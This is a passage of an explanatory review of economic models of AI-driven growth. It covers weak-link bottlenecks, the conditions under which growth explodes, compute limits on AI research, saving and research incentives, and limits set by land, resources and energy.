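| Machines never learn to do some of them | Falls to zero | Falls to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year |
| Machines take over all of them by a finite date | Rises to 100% | Explosive |
| People always do some, but a share that shrinks towards zero | Settles at about 36% | Exponential or explosive, depending on the strength of the feedback |

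In the first ending, people eventually receive all the income even though machines do nearly all the work, because only human labour is still scarce. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, such as caring for a dementia patient through the night or rewiring a renovated building.

They simulated each ending at two speeds. If machines keep improving 3.6 points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. Charles Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk put this at 15%. The three endings produce almost identical paths for the next 75 years, so the historical pattern could continue for most of a lifetime without anyone being able to tell which ending the economy was heading for.

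In the fast version, all machines improve like those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a still faster version in the May slides, growth reaches 13% by 2040. The fast simulation in the March draft starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so the simulated economy has already departed from its historical growth rate at the start.

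### How close the economy is to the threshold

If people always keep some tasks but their share shrinks towards zero, the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back. In this model, a 1% rise in the stock of ideas makes machines θ_k percent more productive at their tasks and people θ_ℓ percent more productive at theirs. Write g_A for the growth rate of ideas, g_y for the growth of income per person, and x for the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Once capital's share of income has settled down,

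g_y = θ_ℓ · g_A + x/(1 − σ)

because people get better at their tasks and concentrate on fewer of them. The pace of automation in turn depends on growth, since better machines and higher wages both give firms a reason to automate:

x = [(θ_k − θ_ℓ) · g_A + g_y]/μ

Here μ measures how steeply the machines' ability drops off towards the hardest tasks. A steep drop slows automation and also lowers capital's long-run share of income, s, which equals 1/(μ(1 − σ)). Combining the equations gives

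g_y = [θ_ℓ + θ_k · s/(1 − s)] · g_A

In the long run, ideas grow at λ/β times the growth rate of output, which pays for research. One complete round of the feedback therefore multiplies a gain by

Φ = (λ/β) · [θ_ℓ + θ_k · s/(1 − s)]

If Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population.

If machines improve as they have in private business, θ_k is 4.13 and Φ is 0.95. Growth then settles at 19% a year if the population grows by 1% a year, but it takes centuries to reach that rate. If machines improve as they have in the computer industry, θ_k is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06. A rough version of the equations then predicts a singularity after 23 years, but in the full simulation it occurs after about 40, because the remaining weak links hold growth back at first.

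A Φ of 0.95 is too close to 1 to be evidence against an explosion. At θ_k = 4.13, Φ exceeds 1 whenever capital's long-run share of income is above 38%, and by Jones and Tonetti's figures that share was already 42% in 2023. Their published results match a μ of 3.93, but their parameter list gives μ as 3.46, which would make Φ 1.13. The list gives 3.93 for the next parameter, so the two values were apparently swapped.

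Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that uses observable quantities:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + x/(1 − σ))/(growth of total output)

With human improvement of 0.5% a year and output growth of 3%, growth explodes at σ = 0.3 if x is above 1.75% a year. ChatGPT's answers imply an x of 1.7%, just below that threshold. If the true figure is half of that, Φ is about 0.6 and long-run growth is just over 1% a year. In the January version, σ was 0.5 and Φ was 1.40, so growth exploded in the central case. Yet that version put income in 2060 only 19% above trend, compared with 13% in the March version. The forecast of slow change over the next few decades is therefore far more robust than any conclusion about growth after that.

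### How fast automation has to be

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that growth can still explode despite weak links if automation is fast enough. The task model gives a rough estimate of the speed required.

As machines multiply, a σ below 1 reduces their share of income, while each newly automated task increases it. When few human tasks are left, the two effects cancel if

x = (1 − σ) · (growth rate of machines per worker)

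At this pace, output grows as fast as the number of machines, as it would under full automation, even though people still do some of the work. The bottleneck therefore no longer weakens the feedback. If automation is slower, people become scarcer relative to machines, and output growth eventually exceeds workforce growth by only x/(1 − σ).

If the machines were AI chips and their total computing power kept doubling every seven months, the tasks left to people would have to halve every 14 months at σ = 0.5, or every 10 months at σ = 0.3. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, they have halved about every 41 years over the past 70 years. In an explosion, the number of machines would grow at an ever higher rate, so automation would also have to keep getting faster.

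These figures apply to the tasks within one activity. AI research could plausibly automate its own tasks this fast for a while, because much of the work is done on computers. Automation at this speed is much harder to imagine in construction or nursing.

### Is AI a break with the past?

Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to decades in which machines got better at one narrow job at a time. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that older data can't include what we have learned in the last three to five years. Coey was responding to the January version, but the model's structure has not changed since.

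One of Coey's objections is that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task by the same percentage. In practice, the scarcer a task becomes, the more a company can earn by automating it, so research should concentrate on the weak links. The omission is serious because targeted research would speed up automation where it matters most. But strong incentives are not always enough to get tasks automated. Health care and construction have long been expensive, and many of their tasks still need people.

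Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. They would matter only if they were good at the tasks that today's machines do badly. Machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they are good enough to do, and Jones and Tonetti show that adding a new method for a task is equivalent to raising the productivity of an existing one.

People and machines might also do the hardest tasks together. Jones and Tonetti assume that a computer never makes people better at the tasks they still do, but a nurse with an AI assistant may be able to care for more patients. If AI raised human productivity at the last tasks by 2% a year instead of 0.5%, growth in the first ending would also settle at 2%. The historical evidence is discouraging, since the baseline of −0.1% a year suggests such gains have been small at best since 1950, but that figure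 depends on ChatGPT's estimates of automation.

Coey expects AI to change λ and β too, and would model AI ideas separately from other ideas, as Davidson and colleagues do. He admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts the model's structure but disputes the timing. It predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical labour around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation implies that such robots won't arrive until the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor thinks this difference explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth, because the size of the workforce no longer limits the economy once the weak link is something other than human labour.

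That is correct within the model, where the explosion begins once the last human tasks are automated. The case for 2030 is much weaker. It takes a trend that METR measured mostly on software tasks and extends it to physical work, and it assumes that ordinary engineering will solve the remaining problems with robot hardware. Charles Jones notes in his slides that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years, counting from the race that the Pentagon's research agency held for them in 2005.

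Electricity, engines and computers all automated a great deal of work, yet American growth stayed near 2% a year. Jones suggests that each of these inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth from slowing, and AI could be the next one.

### Bottlenecks inside research

Faster research drives most of the explosive scenarios, so weak links in research matter even more than weak links in the wider economy. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

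Benjamin Jones analysed this problem for individual research fields, from cancer drugs to software design. In his model, a laboratory can move the money it saves on automated tasks to the remaining ones, so the gains are larger than in Jones and Tonetti's formula. If σ is 0.5 and AI is a hundred times as productive as people at tasks that account for half of a field's costs, research speeds up 3.3-fold. Making the AI infinitely productive at those tasks raises the speedup only to 4-fold. Keeping it a hundred times as productive but extending it to tasks that account for three quarters of costs raises the speedup to 9.5-fold. After a certain point, the speedup depends mainly on the range of tasks AI can do. He proposes linking AI benchmarks to the tasks of each field to find out where that range is growing.

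Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into stages and find that AI helps much more with some than with others. It helps a lot with design, as AlphaFold has in biology, but its help with generating questions is subtler. AI also does better in fields with plentiful data than in physics, where the anomalies that lead to new theories are rare.

In AI research, the scarce input may be computing power instead of people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes possible shortages of human labour, computing power for experiments, computing power to run the AI researchers, and computing power to train the next model. Each could reduce how much a more capable AI speeds up further progress. Automating the last human task would remove only the shortage of human labour.

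Experiments have received the most attention. Here, research input combines thinking, by people or AI, with the chips used for tests. The parameter σ measures how easily one can replace the other. As in the drug laboratory, a hundredfold increase in thinking with no additional chips would raise research input about 30-fold at σ = 2, not quite double it at σ = 0.5, and leave it unchanged at σ = 0.

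Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimates of this σ and got two opposite results. In their baseline model, thinking and computing power are strong substitutes, so an explosion in software could happen with a fixed stock of chips. In their alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, σ is about zero. If researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, each test uses more chips as those models grow, and the same stock of chips can run fewer tests.

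Both results come from the same limited data on computing power and wages, so the disagreement is about whether researchers need experiments on large models. Researchers can use careful thought in place of more chips if they can learn what they need from small models, but not if ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure this trade-off directly.

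If σ is near zero, software research with a fixed stock of chips behaves like research by a constant number of people, and progress slows as a power law. Progress could still be rapid while companies keep buying chips, because research input could grow as fast as the supply of computing power. Research input could accelerate for long only if feedback also produced more or better chips.

### What AI still can't do in research

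There is little direct evidence on how many tasks in AI research still need people. In one test in 2026, frontier AI agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of computing power on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but they give an example of a weak link, because automating the engineering was not enough to produce acceptable research.

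Skill at choosing experiments would matter most if computing power is the scarce input. If σ is near zero, adding more AI researchers of the same quality achieves nothing, but researchers who chose experiments twice as well would get as much from their chips as others would from twice as many. Better judgment can therefore relieve the bottleneck, but only up to a point, because even perfectly chosen experiments would still have to be run.

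Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* tries to cover the whole job of AI research and development. Named after the US government's database of occupations, it lists more than sixty tasks at an AI company in six categories and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Repeated ratings could show how fast the human share is shrinking, which Jones and Tonetti had to get from ChatGPT. For now, the ratings also depend on judgment. AI companies make their own assessments, and FutureSearch (2026) reports that the documentation for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon lists the thresholds for both automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached.

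Outside AI research, much of the work left to people is physical. If a laboratory used AI to generate ten times as many hypotheses but couldn't test any more than before, most would have to wait, and research would speed up only to the extent that AI helped choose the ones worth testing.

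## Could weak incentives or scarce resources stop the acceleration?

Weak incentives could slow the acceleration, but the models give little reason to think they would stop it. Scarce resources must stop it eventually. Output could probably rise more than a hundredfold before the Earth's energy limits ended the acceleration, but a shortage of some other essential resource could end it much sooner.

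### Would people save enough?

Most of the models so far assume that the economy invests a constant share of its output. If people consumed a growing share of it instead, investment would fall and the feedback would weaken. Trammell and Korinek therefore work out how much savers would choose to save when machines make everything, so that output is Y = A · K.

A machine that costs one unit of output produces A units a year, so A is also the interest rate. People who plan ahead save until a unit of consumption given up today is worth exactly as much as what it will buy later. This condition, the Euler equation, implies

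growth rate of consumption = (A − δ)/η

Here δ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If consumption doubles, an extra unit is worth half as much at η = 1 and a quarter as much at η = 2.

If A keeps rising while δ and η stay constant, consumption growth rises without limit. Suppose A starts at 5% and rises by 2% a year, with δ = 1% and η = 2. Consumption then grows by 2% a year at first, 6% after 50 years and 18% after 100. At η = 4 these rates are half as high, but they still rise.

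People must invest to consume this much, so saving can't disappear. When η is above 1, the share of output saved in this economy approaches 1/η, which is half at η = 2 and a quarter at η = 4.

Saving could fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration only if η rose towards infinity as people got richer. If η rose in proportion to consumption, for instance, the saving rate would fall to zero and the number of machines would level off. Output would then grow only as fast as A, or 2% a year in the example. If people eventually had everything they wanted, consumption would stop growing. New products make this less likely, because they give people new reasons to consume.

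Who owns the machines also matters. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence from Andrew Berg and colleagues that people who live mainly on wages save less than those who live on capital, so automation could raise saving by shifting income to owners. Other economists have studied cases where impatient retirees own most of the capital. A high δ only delays the acceleration, since A eventually outgrows any constant. But if retirees spent all their wealth and young workers earned too little to buy machines, investment could stop.

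*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) also lets households choose how much to save, and still finds a path on which output becomes infinite at a finite date. In the model, doing a task generates data, which makes machines better at that task. Data has diminishing returns but never wears out. If the economy saves a constant share of output and machines don't wear out either, the stocks of data and machines grow roughly in step. The productivity of machines is then proportional to a power of their number, and growth is hyperbolic. With an exponent of 0.5 and machines initially growing by 5% a year, output becomes infinite after 40 years.

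With a fixed number of machines, the share of tasks left to people would shrink only as a power law. The result shows that optimal saving is compatible with a singularity even when tasks are gross complements. However, Farboodi and colleagues keep η constant, so they don't test preferences in which η varies, the only kind that could prevent a singularity.

### When new ideas destroy old profits

Companies pay for research because a successful invention gives them an advantage until someone else makes a better one. Economists call this process creative destruction. If AI speeds up innovation, each invention stays ahead for less time and earns less. In many models of this kind, machines or other goods are already the only research input, yet growth doesn't explode. Trammell and Korinek explain that if innovations arrived ever faster, the expected profit from each would fall towards zero, and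 companies would stop paying for research.

Falling research costs can offset the weaker incentive that comes from a shorter lead over competitors. If an invention earns $10 million a year and keeps its lead for ten years, a company can spend up to $100 million developing it, ignoring interest. If the lead shrinks to one year, the limit falls to $10 million. AI that makes research ten times cheaper would leave the incentive intact. Creative destruction therefore limits growth when some expensive part of innovation doesn't get cheaper.

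Aghion and colleagues built a model with such a part in the appendix to their chapter. Innovation has two stages:

1. A new general-purpose technology, such as the electric motor, appears as a by-product of experience with the previous one. AI can speed up this stage.
2. People then do research to find a product that uses the technology. When they succeed, productivity rises by a constant factor.

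If the first stage takes 1/μ years on average, and n researchers complete the second in 1/(a·n) years, then

average growth rate = ln(productivity factor)/(1/μ + 1/(a·n))

A faster first stage shortens the wait between innovations, but it also brings forward the research that will displace today's product. This makes today's product less valuable and reduces n.

The table shows the model's solution for one set of values. Each innovation doubles productivity, the interest rate is 10%, and the second stage would take ten years on average to complete if the whole workforce did research. The exponent on the intermediate good in production is 0.5.

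| Average length of first stage | Share of workforce in research during second stage | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 68% | 1.07% |
| 10 years | 53% | 2.39% |
| 5 years | 45% | 2.55% |
| 6 months | 35% | 2.37% |
| No time at all | 33% | 2.31% |

Shortening the first stage raises growth until the stage lasts about five years. Below that, the loss of researchers outweighs the shorter wait, and growth falls slightly.

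The model of Aghion and colleagues shows that partly automated research can slow growth, but not that it can end it. They conclude that human research, and growth with it, would fall to zero as the first stage became instantaneous, but their equations don't support this. If nobody did research, no later product would displace a new one, so its inventor would keep the profits forever. If research is worthwhile under those conditions, some people will do it however short the first stage becomes.

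They also point out that explosive growth would become possible again if machines could do the second stage. If speeding up the first stage cost money, companies would have less reason to pay for it as profits fell. But governments could fund research directly, or offer prizes that don't depend on how long an invention stays ahead.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

Even well-funded research might have a maximum speed. The rival models of Young, Peretto and others raise this possibility, because in them a larger population develops more products instead of improving each one faster. Trammell's *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation* compares these models with semi-endogenous ones.

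He found that almost all of the rival models implausibly imply that an economy could reach infinite output by cutting its product range fast enough. Growth in these models depends on the number of researchers per product, so it would accelerate as the same researchers concentrated on fewer and fewer products. The models also assume that enough of the old products can make up for a lack of new ones, so the shrinking range would not prevent output from growing.

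One way to avoid this conclusion is to assume that extra researchers soon stop helping. In the extreme case, automated research can approach but not exceed a fixed rate of progress. If machines also made the goods, output would then grow double-exponentially at most, which rules out a singularity but not acceleration. With a maximum rate of 2% a year, the growth rate would double every 35 years, and with 5%, every 14 years.

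Alternatively, economies may have wasted most of their research on unnecessary variety, because every entrepreneur needs a separate product to protect with a patent or trade secret. If so, AI researchers that coordinated could make growth extremely fast without being smarter or more numerous than people. Trammell thinks this is much less plausible. His working paper *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) calculates that, under standard assumptions, returning to the product variety of early modern times would eventually benefit people as much as a hundredfold rise in income. It calls the severely diminishing returns needed to avoid this result "empirically questionable".

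In a model by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), each firm finds improvements harder to make until it runs out of ideas and closes. New firms then introduce technologies with more room for improvement, so growth continues at a constant rate. This could explain why research on individual products becomes less productive even if ideas aren't getting harder to find in the economy as a whole. Trammell's best guess is that research productivity has fallen mostly, but not entirely, because ideas have become harder to find.

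### Land as a small but fixed share of the economy

Machines can build more machines, but not more land. Trammell and Korinek add land, W, to a Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A · F(K, L)^ᾱ · W^(1 − ᾱ)

F combines machines and people, and ᾱ is their joint share of income. If machines can replace people in making goods, F eventually grows in proportion to K. The growth rate of output is then g_A + ᾱ times the growth rate of machines. In the long run machines grow as fast as output, so

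long-run growth rate = g_A/(1 − ᾱ)

With land, growth therefore settles at a constant rate instead of accelerating forever, but that rate can be very high. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5% of income. If their share is 5%, long-run growth is 20 times g_A. Before automation, with capital receiving 33% of income and a constant population, growth was about 1.5 times g_A. Automation thus raises growth about 13-fold, from 2% a year to 27%.

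The rise in growth could take a very long time. If machines initially grow by 5% a year and g_A is 1.34%, output grows by 6% a year at the start, 9% after 50 years, 13% after 100 and 21% after 200. But land would hardly slow growth during that time. Even with no technological progress, the growth of machines would take 400 years to fall to half its initial rate.

If machines also do research, land may not prevent a singularity. The condition for hyperbolic growth under partial automation still applies, with ᾱ in place of α. At β = 3, λ = 1 and a land share of 5%, machines would have to do only 15% of research tasks to produce a singularity. If they did all of them, land's share would have to exceed λ/β, or about a third, to prevent one.

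Growth has accelerated before despite fixed land. For most of human history, food limited population, which grew roughly in proportion to output. Michael Kremer showed in 1993 that a model with this feature can explain why population growth accelerated over the past million years. More people had more ideas, which let the same land feed still more people.

### An essential resource

The Cobb-Douglas function may be too optimistic, because it assumes that enough machines can always make up for a lack of land. If a fixed resource is a gross complement to machines, its share of income rises as machines multiply, and output eventually becomes proportional to

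Z · W

where Z is the efficiency with which the economy uses the resource. Growth then depends entirely on resource-saving ideas. If machines do the research and their number grows with output, Z follows the same equation as in an economy with automated research but human production. Its growth rate is proportional to Z^(λ − β). If λ is less than β, growth fades as a power law, even though machines do all the work in both production and research.

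Growth would start to slow roughly when the resource's share of income reached λ/β. How soon that happens depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between the resource and machines, where machines are measured as their number times their productivity. The table assumes a fixed supply of a resource that receives 5% of income today, with λ/β = 1/3 and no resource-saving ideas.

| σ | Rise in machines before growth slows | Rise in output by then | Upper limit on the rise in output |
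|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6 times | 2.3 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 9.5 times | 6.7 times | 20 times |
| 0.8 | 8,100 times | 2,000 times | 160,000 times |

Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of acceleration before resources become the main constraint. The table supports this if σ is close to 1, but if σ is 0.3, output can reach only a little more than twice its starting level before growth slows.

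The studies they cite often put the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs far below 1 over short periods but much higher over longer ones, as people develop better equipment and methods. This could make resources a greater obstacle to an explosion than to ordinary growth. An economy that doubled every year would have little time to redesign its factories around a scarce material, although automated research might speed up the redesign.

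The table also assumes that the supply can't increase, which isn't yet true of energy. Trammell and Korinek note that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. Rare-earth metals are widespread in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so people could extract more of them if energy were abundant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise predicts that industrial growth will accelerate as robots build more robots and factories, until natural resources become scarce.

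### Superintelligence and physical limits

Physical laws may also limit how productive machines can become. Aghion and colleagues explore this in the last of their four examples of a singularity, which divides tasks into cognitive and physical ones. An AI improves its own cognitive productivity, C, according to

growth rate of C = C^ω

If ω is positive, C becomes infinite at a finite date. If physical tasks are essential, this alone may raise output only modestly. But if unlimited intelligence can improve physical technology without limit through research, physical productivity becomes infinite, and so does output.

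A maximum on physical productivity could also stop the acceleration. If people did the physical work, their number would limit output, even with an infinitely intelligent AI. If machines did that work, output could still grow exponentially, but its growth rate could not keep rising. For example, if a robot needs at least a year to build a copy of itself, the number of robots can double every year, but no faster.

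Power plants already face such a limit. By Carnot's theorem, a plant that runs on steam at 600°C and releases heat at 25°C can convert at most 66% of the heat into useful work, so a plant that is 40% efficient can never double its power output from the same heat at those temperatures. Aghion and colleagues contrast this with computers, which became about 10^11 times faster between the Second World War and 2016 but can't make up for such weak links.

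The number of useful ideas may also be limited. Trammell and Korinek observe that β must then eventually rise without bound, stopping technological progress. If an essential resource is also fixed, output would approach a ceiling. This limit might not be visible in past data, since β could look constant until most of the possible ideas had been found.

### How long energy could last

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculated when steadily growing energy use would reach several physical limits. Smith works for the space company Blue Origin. If energy use grows continuously at a rate r, the time until it reaches a limit is

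ln(limit/current use)/r

Making a limit a thousand times higher therefore adds only 6.9/r years, or 46 years at 15% growth. The table applies their formulas, including to a 30% growth rate that they did not consider.

| Growth in energy use | All sunlight that reaches the Earth | Waste heat raises the Earth to 100°C | Entire output of the Sun | Expansion at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
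| 1% a year | 910 years | 1,000 years | 3,060 years | 4,360 years |
| 3% a year | 303 years | 333 years | 1,020 years | 1,343 years |
| 15% a year | 61 years | 67 years | 204 years | 237 years |
| 30% a year | 30 years | 33 years | 102 years | 111 years |

The waste-heat limit applies to energy sources such as nuclear fusion, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The oceans contain enough fusion fuel for about 147 years at 15% growth, but the heat would become unbearable long before the fuel ran out.

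Nachtrieb and Smith take their 15% growth rate from the recent growth in AI's electricity use, but apply it to all of today's energy use. AI used only 1.5% of electricity in 2024. At 15% growth, it would take AI 28 years just to use as much electricity as the whole world does now. The dates for 15% growth are therefore too early as forecasts for AI, but useful for an economy whose total energy use grows that fast.

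Waste heat would cause serious harm long before the oceans boiled. It would warm the Earth by 3°C if it reached about 4% of the sunlight the planet absorbs, or roughly 250 times present energy use. Energy use growing at 15% a year would reach that level in 37 years. An economy could avoid some of this heat by relying on sunlight or moving industry into space.

None of these directly limits output, because output can rise without more energy if people get more value from each unit of energy. But this again depends on finding ideas. If λ is less than β, ideas alone can't keep growth accelerating once the energy supply stops increasing.

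### What a predicted infinity means

Output can't be infinite, so a model that predicts a singularity must stop describing the economy before the predicted date. The prediction still implies that the feedback between ideas, machines and output is strong enough to keep growth accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

On the hyperbolic path from the first section, output becomes infinite after 50 years. It reaches 10 times its initial level after 45 years, 100 times after 49.5 years, and 10,000 times about two days before the singularity. Raising a physical limit from 100 to 10,000 times initial output would therefore prolong the acceleration by less than six months. By then, however, the predicted growth rate would be so high that the time needed to build factories or run experiments would probably have slowed growth already.

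Similarly, Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation in which output becomes infinite within six years. This implies that, under their assumptions, some constraint missing from the simulation would have to slow growth before then. We can't infer from it how large the economy would be by that point.

Slower acceleration leaves more time before the limits matter. In an earlier example, machines did all production and research, and β was 3. Output growth started at 6.25% a year and led to a singularity after 80 years. The next table shows when that economy would reach several energy limits if its energy use grew in proportion to output.

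| Limit | Rise in output | Year reached | Growth rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 3°C | 250 times | 54 | 19% |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,600 times | 67 | 38% |
| Waste heat raises the Earth to 100°C | 22,000 times | 69 | 46% |
| Entire output of the Sun | 19 trillion times | 79.8 | 2,800% |

Growth would accelerate for more than half a century and triple before waste heat warmed the planet by 3°C. The last row is much less believable, because the economy would have to expand from the Earth to the whole solar system in about a decade.

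Even expansion to other stars could not sustain exponential growth forever. Nothing travels faster than light, so the number of stars within reach can grow at most with the cube of time. Energy use could keep rising, but only as a power law. After 1,000 years of expansion at the speed of light, energy use would be growing by 0.3% a year.
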